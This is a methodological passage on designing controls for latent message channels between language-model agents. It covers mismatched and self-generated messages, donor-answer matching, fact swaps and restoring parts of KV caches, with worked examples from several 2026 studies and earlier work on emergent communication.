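| Outputs that follow the donor | Donors drawn freely (c = 25%) | Donors with a different answer (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Half | 25% | 12.5% |
| All | 25% | 0% |

With freely drawn donors, the receiver scores 25% whether it ignores the message or always follows it, so the score can't distinguish misdirection from lost information. If donors must have a different answer, misdirection pushes the score below chance, but the pairing effect also grows. A perfect channel whose receiver always follows the message would have a pairing effect of 75 points with freely drawn donors and 100 points with different-answer donors.

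This explains the 0.0% on Dream-7B's table-lookup task. Gazzaev and colleagues choose donors with a different answer wherever possible, so a receiver that always follows the message must get everything wrong. The 9.8% score under silence suggests about ten equally likely answers. If donors had been drawn without regard to their answers, the same receiver would have scored about 10%, and the pairing effect would have been about 90 points, the same as the gain over silence. About ten points of the reported 100-point effect therefore come from the choice of donors. The channel still clearly works, and the fact-swap experiments also indicate that the receiver follows it.

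HM-Synth doesn't fit this pattern, although its donors also had different answers. If the receiver had followed mismatched messages to the donors' answers as reliably as it used matched messages, it would have scored about 3%. It scored 9.3%, close to its score with silence. Perhaps the receiver simply lost information and had to guess, because a fact from another example's chain doesn't connect to anything in the receiver's own text.

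When answers are open-ended, as on GSM8K, a donor rarely has the same answer as the target, so a receiver that always followed the donor would score close to zero without any special rule. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the experimenter needs to state the rule and the resulting value of c.

One Draft-KV result doesn't show whether mismatched messages misdirected the receiver or reduced it to random choices. The experimenters drew donors freely within each benchmark. On the four-option MMLU-Redux benchmark, a receiver that scored 37.45% alone fell to 25.80% with mismatched messages from a 4-billion-parameter sender. A receiver that always followed the donor would score about the same, but so would one that chose at random. Checking whether the output is readable can't distinguish these cases, because the scoring takes the option letter to which the receiver assigns the highest probability,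 so every output counts as a valid answer. The large drop was unusual, since mismatched scores stayed near 36% with senders of other sizes.

### Checking whether the receiver followed the donor

The direct test is to count how often the receiver gives the donor's answer. On the original registry task with Qwen3-8B, Cheng and colleagues found that 64.2% to 64.8% of outputs matched the donor's answer in the three runs, with unreadable outputs counted as non-matches.

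Some of those matches must be accidental. With the irrelevant registry, where the receiver had no access to the donor's cache, 20.8% to 23.4% of its outputs happened to match the same donor's answer. If outputs that didn't follow the donor matched it at that rate, the share that did follow it was about

$$f=\frac{64.5-21.8}{100-21.8}\approx 55\%$$

Donors in this condition probably shared the target's answer less often than chance would predict. The receiver matched the donor's answer 64.5% of the time, so if a quarter of the donors had shared the target's answer, those matches alone would have produced about 16% correct answers. The receiver got only 11.1% correct.

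The baseline matters as much as the match rate. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaces the image part of a model's KV cache with the same part from another image. In some conditions the model gave the donor image's answer even without a swap, so the paper reports the increase over no swap on the same images. It also swaps in images with changes unrelated to the task, which lowered accuracy by about 1 point, with an interval from −2.3 to 4.6. Because this swap had little effect on accuracy, damage is a poor explanation for answers that move towards the donor's.

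*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a self-swap as the baseline, replacing the model's internal states with identical copies. This also reveals any side effects of the replacement procedure. The experimenters count answers and measure how much swapping in a donor's states raises the probability of the donor's answer relative to the correct one. The second measure can detect a shift towards the donor's answer that is too small to change the output.

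Guessing rates make a poor baseline when the receiver can do the task. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) swaps internal states between multiple-choice questions about images and finds that the model adopts the donor's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, below the chance rate of 25%. But a model that ignored the swap, got 75% of questions right and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options would match a donor with a different answer only about 8% of the time. A rate in this range is therefore expected if the model uses nothing from the donor. This agrees with the paper's conclusion, but only a rate measured without the swap can confirm it.

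It also helps to measure how often a swap changes the original answer separately from how often it produces the donor's answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) does this for a model that works through short sequential problems in its hidden states. Replacing the state at the start of the latent steps changed the answer in 98.7% of cases and produced the donor's answer in 90.1%. Two latent steps later, the figures were 91.0% and 71.5%. At that point, nearly a fifth of the swaps changed the answer to something other than the donor's, which could be damage or an incomplete transfer.

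A low match rate doesn't always mean that the receiver ignored the donor, because the donor's message may be wrong. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) changes one number in a question to create a twin with a different answer, then gives the model its latent reasoning for the twin while it answers the original. Counting only pairs that the model gets right without a swap raises the rate at which it gives the twin's answer to 91% in one stage of training and 76% in another. The same restriction would hardly change the registry results, where matched caches gave nearly perfect scores, but it could matter on QASC, where almost a fifth of answers were wrong even with matched messages.

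### What to report together

An experimenter can sort outputs into four groups: correct, the donor's answer, another wrong answer, or unreadable. Examples where the donor and target have the same answer need a separate count, because a correct output also matches the donor. Reporting these groups for silence, matched messages and mismatched messages, along with the rule for choosing donors, lets readers tell lost information, damage and misdirection apart. The silent condition also shows how often outputs match the donor's answer by chance.

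Gazzaev and colleagues don't report donor matches or unreadable outputs for the mismatched QASC condition, but we can work out what each explanation predicts. Every donor had a different answer from the target. Suppose the receiver otherwise performs as it does in silence, with its errors spread evenly over the seven wrong options.

| What mismatched messages do to the receiver | Share of outputs affected | Donor's answer | Unreadable |
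|---|---|---|---|
| Make it follow the donor | 36% | 38% | 0% |
| Make it choose at random | 43% | 8% | 0% |
| Make its output unreadable | 36% | 3% | 36% |

All three would produce the observed 46.8%. The first calculation, for example, solves (1 − f) × 72.6% = 46.8% for f, then adds the few accidental matches among the remaining outputs. The predicted donor-match rates differ so much that a rough count would distinguish misdirection from damage.

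When donors are drawn freely, an experimenter may be able to estimate following from accuracy alone. Divide the questions by whether the donor has the same answer, and let d be the share of outputs that are unreadable. The accuracy in the two groups is then

$$A_{\text{same}}=f+(1-f-d)\,a,\qquad A_{\text{different}}=(1-f-d)\,a$$

and the difference between them is f, however much damage there is. This assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard, which the experimenter can check by comparing their scores in the silent condition. Cheng and colleagues' MedQA experiment has 112 questions whose donor shares the answer and 388 whose donor doesn't, so they could make this estimate from the outputs they already have.

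## What kind of information a passed test shows

A positive pairing effect shows that the receiver benefits from something specific to the example. Any example-specific information that helps the receiver can produce this effect. The message might contain the fact the designers meant to send, only the sender's guess at the answer, or something the receiver could have worked out for itself.

### Agents that could communicate about noise

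Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt a game devised by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues. The sender and receiver see the same two pictures of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver sees the pictures in random order and has to pick the target. After training, the receiver picked correctly 100% of the time, against 50% by chance. Replacing each symbol with one sent for another pair would presumably have cut its accuracy to about 50%, so this channel would easily pass a mismatched control.

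Agents can pass the test even when their symbols don't stand for things like beavers. When Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the trained agents vectors of random numbers in place of the pictures, the agents still succeeded 95% of the time. Agents trained on a harder version, in which the receiver sees a different photograph of each thing, scored 87% on random vectors.

The agents seem to have learned to compare the two inputs. The sender's most likely symbol changed for more than 99% of the noise pairs when the other vector became the target. A symbol that meant "the one with the larger value of feature 300" would work equally well for animals, weapons and noise.

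Bouchacourt and Baroni slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the agents extracted no information about concepts. Agents trained on the harder version scored 83% on it, so their symbols must have depended on something that two photographs of a beaver have in common. The agents could have done this by comparing a single feature, because the features came from a network that had learned to recognise objects. The symbols could therefore carry information about concepts without standing for them.

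*Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) used a larger version of the game, in which the receiver chose among 128 pictures. Some agents trained on identical pictures, while others trained on randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred copies, so that the sender and receiver rarely saw the same pixels.

| Training pictures | Vision network | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy on noise |
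|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | separate | 91.2% | 43.4% |
| Identical | shared | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| Altered | separate | 81.5% | 0.8% |
| Altered | shared | 82.2% | 0.8% |

The agents that trained on altered pictures scored at about chance (0.8%) on noise, so they could no longer communicate about it. They also did about ten points worse on pictures. If mismatched symbols reduce every receiver to chance, the other agents have the larger pairing effect even though their code is more opaque, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how meaningful the messages are.

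### Length, scale and other side cues

A message can also convey information through a feature that nobody thinks of as its content. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes this risk in systems where one model explains its answers to another. The models could learn a trivial protocol in which the explainer writes a period for positive examples and a comma for negative ones. Swapping the explanations would ruin the receiver's accuracy, even though each contained only one bit.

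That bit is real information, and the channel delivers it, but it would be wrong to describe the channel as transmitting reasoning. A change in formatting could also destroy a side cue.

In a latent channel, the obvious cues are the number of positions and the size of the vectors. Cheng and colleagues' experiments rule out length, because all the caches in a comparison are equally long. The Dream-7B channel in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* always sends four vectors. Its encoder normalises each one, and its projector rescales the result to the usual size of the model's input vectors, so scale can't convey much either.

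When messages can vary in size, an experimenter could rescale each mismatched message to the size of the matched one. If accuracy recovers, the receiver was using the size.

### Evidence or a verdict

The most important side cue is the sender's own answer. In the QASC experiments, the sender might pass on its fact or the option it chose from the eight, and either would produce a positive pairing effect.

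Gazzaev and colleagues trained their encoder to preserve the correct option, which makes it more likely that the message carries the sender's choice of answer. The encoder also reads the sender's hidden state at the answer position, where one would expect to find the sender's current guess. The message can hold 512 numbers, but identifying one of eight options takes only three bits.

The receiver's accuracy could come from having a second opinion. If the sender alone would be right 72.6% of the time, like the receiver without messages, and their errors are independent, then both are right on 52.7% of questions and exactly one is on 39.8%. If the receiver settles on the right answer in 71% of those split cases, it scores 80.8%, its score with four exchanges. Doing so in 88% of them gives 87.8%, its score with one late exchange. Real errors probably overlap, which would make these scores harder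 to reach. Still, the results could arise without the sender's fact crossing the channel.

Research on explanations uses simulatability tests, in which one model gets explanations of another model's decisions and then predicts its decisions on new cases. Researchers sometimes replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the second model can't just solve the original task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) added a baseline that explains Class_0 with its real name, "surgeon". This baseline scored higher than every other concept-based method tested, although it gives no information about how the model decides. The equivalent control for a channel is a message that contains only the sender's answer. If the receiver does as well with that as with the full message, there is no evidence that the rest of the message helps.

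*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) deals with the problem by separating explanations that give away the answer from those that don't, measuring the benefit in each group, and averaging the two results. But it estimates that human explanations in one dataset give away the answer about 97% of the time. In a sample of 1,000, the 30 or so that don't would therefore determine half the score. *Evaluating Explanations* also questions how averaging solves the problem when the explanations are trivial.

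With text messages, an experimenter can delete the stated answer directly. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied debates between copies of one language model. They gave the receiver the other agents' full responses, only the final answers, or only the reasoning, and measured how far each version moved the receiver towards the other agents' answer. The reasoning had more influence than the answer alone, though the effects varied by model. However, deleting the final answer doesn't hide it from the receiver if the reasoning makes it obvious.

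An experimenter can't delete such a line from a latent message, but can reuse the message with several questions. Suppose a sender reads a registry that pairs four signal words with four entities, along with a question about one of the words. The experimenter stores the sender's message and gives it to the receiver with a question about each word in turn. If the message contains the registry, the receiver can answer all four questions. If it contains only the sender's answer, a receiver that follows it gets the original question right and the other three wrong.

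The table-lookup task comes close to this test. When the agent with the table had to send its message before learning which slot was requested, Dream-7B did hardly better than with no message. A message containing the whole table would have let the receiver answer, because the receiver knows the slot. The channel evidently conveys one selected code rather than the whole table. This is expected, because Gazzaev and colleagues trained the encoder to preserve the requested slot and the returned code.

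It is less clear what crosses the channel in Cheng and colleagues' registry task. They define the sender's cache as depending on both the registry and the question, so the sender could have looked up the answer itself. When the receiver was given a mismatched cache from another example, it mostly gave that example's answer. It can't have found that answer by looking up its own signal word, because each example has its own made-up words. The cache must have supplied either the other example's question or its answer.

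Another of their experiments suggests that the receiver was reading the sender's prompt. LatentMAS has a setting that discards the agents' prompts from the cache and passes on only the newest latent positions. With this setting, accuracy was about 3.5% for both matched and mismatched caches. If the latent steps contained a clear verdict, matched caches should have scored higher than mismatched ones. But only about 19% of outputs were readable, so Cheng and colleagues reasonably don't treat this as a clean test of where the information was.

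### Messages the receiver could have produced itself

Because a LatentMAS sender is a copy of the receiver and reads the same question, its message may contain useful work that the receiver could have done just as well. Zhang and Emu test for this with the messages that the receiver generated for itself, which divide the pairing effect in two:

pairing effect = [A(self-generated) − A(mismatched)] + [A(matched) − A(self-generated)]

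The second bracket is the gain from having another agent produce the message. For the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the pairing effect of +5.17 points is the sum of +7.17 from the first bracket and −2.00 from the second. The receiver did better with the sender's message than with one about another question, but slightly better still with its own. This last difference is six answers out of 300, and its 95% interval includes zero, so it doesn't show that self-generated messages are better. Still, the result means that the positive pairing effect isn't evidence that a second agent is needed.

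For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the pairing effect was +1.88 points, with an interval that includes zero. The gain over the self-generated message was larger, at +10.00 points, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. Zhang and Emu infer that another agent can add value even when a message about the right problem does little better than one about the wrong problem.

Comparing every kind of message with silence makes this result easier to interpret. The figures, in percentage points, follow from the published differences.

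| Model and benchmark | Mismatched | Self-generated | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.17 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | +8.33 | +8.33 | +15.00 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | +8.13 | 0.00 | +10.00 |

On MATH-500, the 8B receiver gained nothing from its own message and 8.13 points from the sender's messages about other problems. So most of the ten-point advantage came from something common to all the sender's messages, perhaps the instructions to plan or criticise. The sample had only 40 problems, and the interval for the advantage is equivalent to one to eight problems. Adding a self-generated message about a different problem would help show how much the instructions contribute, and would be more worthwhile with a larger sample.

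Debates in text need the same comparison. Batra and colleagues ran a matched condition in which each agent reconsidered its own answer for as many rounds without seeing the others' responses. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point in two of three models, and by less in the third, compared with a vote among independent agents that used equal computation. Agents that debated were also unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents that reflected alone. Identical text had a different influence when the experimenters attributed it to the receiver, so a fair comparison between self-generated and received text would attribute both to the same source.

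### Removing only the useful facts

A mismatched message changes almost everything about the sender's input. It removes the facts the receiver needs, but it also replaces the question and supplies facts that may mislead. For an answer-irrelevant message, the experimenter runs the sender on the same example, with the same question and instructions, and replaces only its private facts with others of the same form that can't answer the question, as with the irrelevant registry.

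Cheng and colleagues use this control to divide the difference between matched and zeroed caches:

A(matched) − A(zeroed) = [A(matched) − A(irrelevant)] + [A(irrelevant) − A(zeroed)]

For Qwen3-8B on the registry task, this is 98.2 = 75.7 + 22.5. The 75.7 points are the value of the right facts. Cheng and colleagues call the other 22.5 the value of generic computation, but that label overstates what the points show. The receiver did no better than guessing with the irrelevant registry, so those points largely reflect how badly it did with zeros.

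The control is also limited because changing the sender's input changes everything the sender computes from it, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a sender that finds no relevant fact may produce a message that amounts to "there is no answer", and the receiver may then decline to choose an option. The matched message would then outperform the control partly because it supplies the fact and partly because it avoids this response.

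Making a fact irrelevant without leaving clues also takes care. When Cheng and colleagues put the registry into paragraphs, they chose made-up words that the model splits into the same number of tokens, so that the replacement wouldn't shift any positions. They then tested rules for guessing the answers without the relevant facts. The best two each got 143 of 500 right (28.6%), compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They had decided in advance to accept a control score of at most 31%.

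This control would suit QASC very well because the sender there has a private fact. The experimenter could replace the sender's useful fact with another distractor and leave the question and options in place. The difference between results with this message and with silence would measure the value of the sender's unaided opinion, and the difference between results with the matched message and with this one would measure what the fact adds. The matched message might still convey only a better-informed verdict, without the fact itself.

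### Changing one fact

All the controls so far check only whether accuracy falls. A stronger test is to change one fact in the sender's input, work out what the answer should become, and check whether the receiver gives that answer. General damage is unlikely to produce the predicted answer, and so is a receiver that uses the message only as a password.

Gazzaev and colleagues built their HM-Synth task for this purpose. In each of its 1,000 test pairs, the receiver's own text is identical, but one of the sender's facts differs, and so does the correct answer. When the researchers swapped the fact, the smaller model, Tiny-A2D, changed its answer in 89.4% of examples and gave the new correct answer in 72.9%. Dream-7B gave the new answer every time in the table-lookup task.

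The 72.9% is also Tiny-A2D's ordinary accuracy with matched messages, probably because giving the receiver the message from the other member of the pair exactly recreates that member's matched condition. The swap therefore adds little to the ordinary score, but the pairs make that score much more informative. A receiver that ignored its messages would give the same answer to both members of a pair and be right about at most one, so its accuracy could not exceed 50%.

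The difference between the two percentages means that in at least 16.5% of examples, the swap changed the answer to something other than the new correct one. The receiver may have combined the new fact wrongly with its own, or it may be sensitive to any change in the message. A second swap, changing a fact that the answer doesn't depend on, could distinguish between these explanations. A receiver that uses the messages properly should then keep its answer.

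Fact swaps don't show whether the sender passes on evidence or only its answer. If the sender works out the answer from the altered fact and sends only that, the receiver's output still changes as predicted. Swaps are also easiest with artificial facts. In an ordinary scientific passage, an altered statement may contradict the others or the model's general knowledge, and the receiver might reasonably reject it.

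### Restoring part of a message

Once a swap has shown that the receiver uses a message, component restoration can help find which part it uses. Zhang and Emu propose starting with a mismatched message and putting back selected components of the matched one, such as certain positions, certain layers, or only the keys. They score the result as

$$\text{NLD}(C)=\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{restored}(C)}-\text{LD}_{\text{mismatched}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{matched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{mismatched}}}$$

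where C is the set of restored components and LD is a difference in the log probability of answers, for instance between the correct one and the donor's. If LD is −2 with the mismatched message, 4 with the matched one and 2.5 after restoring some positions, the score is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Restoring nothing gives 0, and restoring everything must give 1, which is a useful check on the code. Zhang and Emu report no restoration results.

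The method could resolve the doubt about what LatentMAS sends. In the registry experiments, the final cache has 544 positions. The first 180 hold the planner's prompt, and the next 40 hold its latent steps. If restoring only the prompt positions brought the score close to 1, and restoring only the latent positions left it near 0, the receiver would mostly be reading the sender's text rather than its "latent thoughts". Cheng and colleagues suggest a similar experiment as a next step.

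The scores of separate components needn't add up to 1. Attention uses keys to find positions and values to supply their content, so restoring only the keys may direct the receiver to the right position but give it the wrong content. Restoring only the values may put the right content at a position the receiver doesn't attend to. Each could score 0 alone, although the two together score 1. Components can also duplicate each other. Later agents' positions contain information drawn from the planner's, so either group might be sufficient on its own, and each would then score close to 1. Batra and colleagues check for this kind of interaction in text by adding the effects of the answer and the reasoning and subtracting the effect of the full message.

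The score is also unstable when the matched and mismatched messages have nearly the same effect. If LD is 0.5 with one and 0.4 with the other, a random fluctuation of 0.1 moves the score by 1. Zhang and Emu therefore compute it only when the difference exceeds the numerical noise between repeated runs. This restriction excludes many of the cases where researchers most want to know what the message contributes.

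A partly restored message is also a mixture that no sender would produce, so a low score may reflect damage from the mixing. Starting from a message that differs in only one fact would reduce this problem, because the two parts of the mixture would agree about everything else. The score would then show where the message encodes that fact, but not whether it encodes it as evidence or as a verdict.
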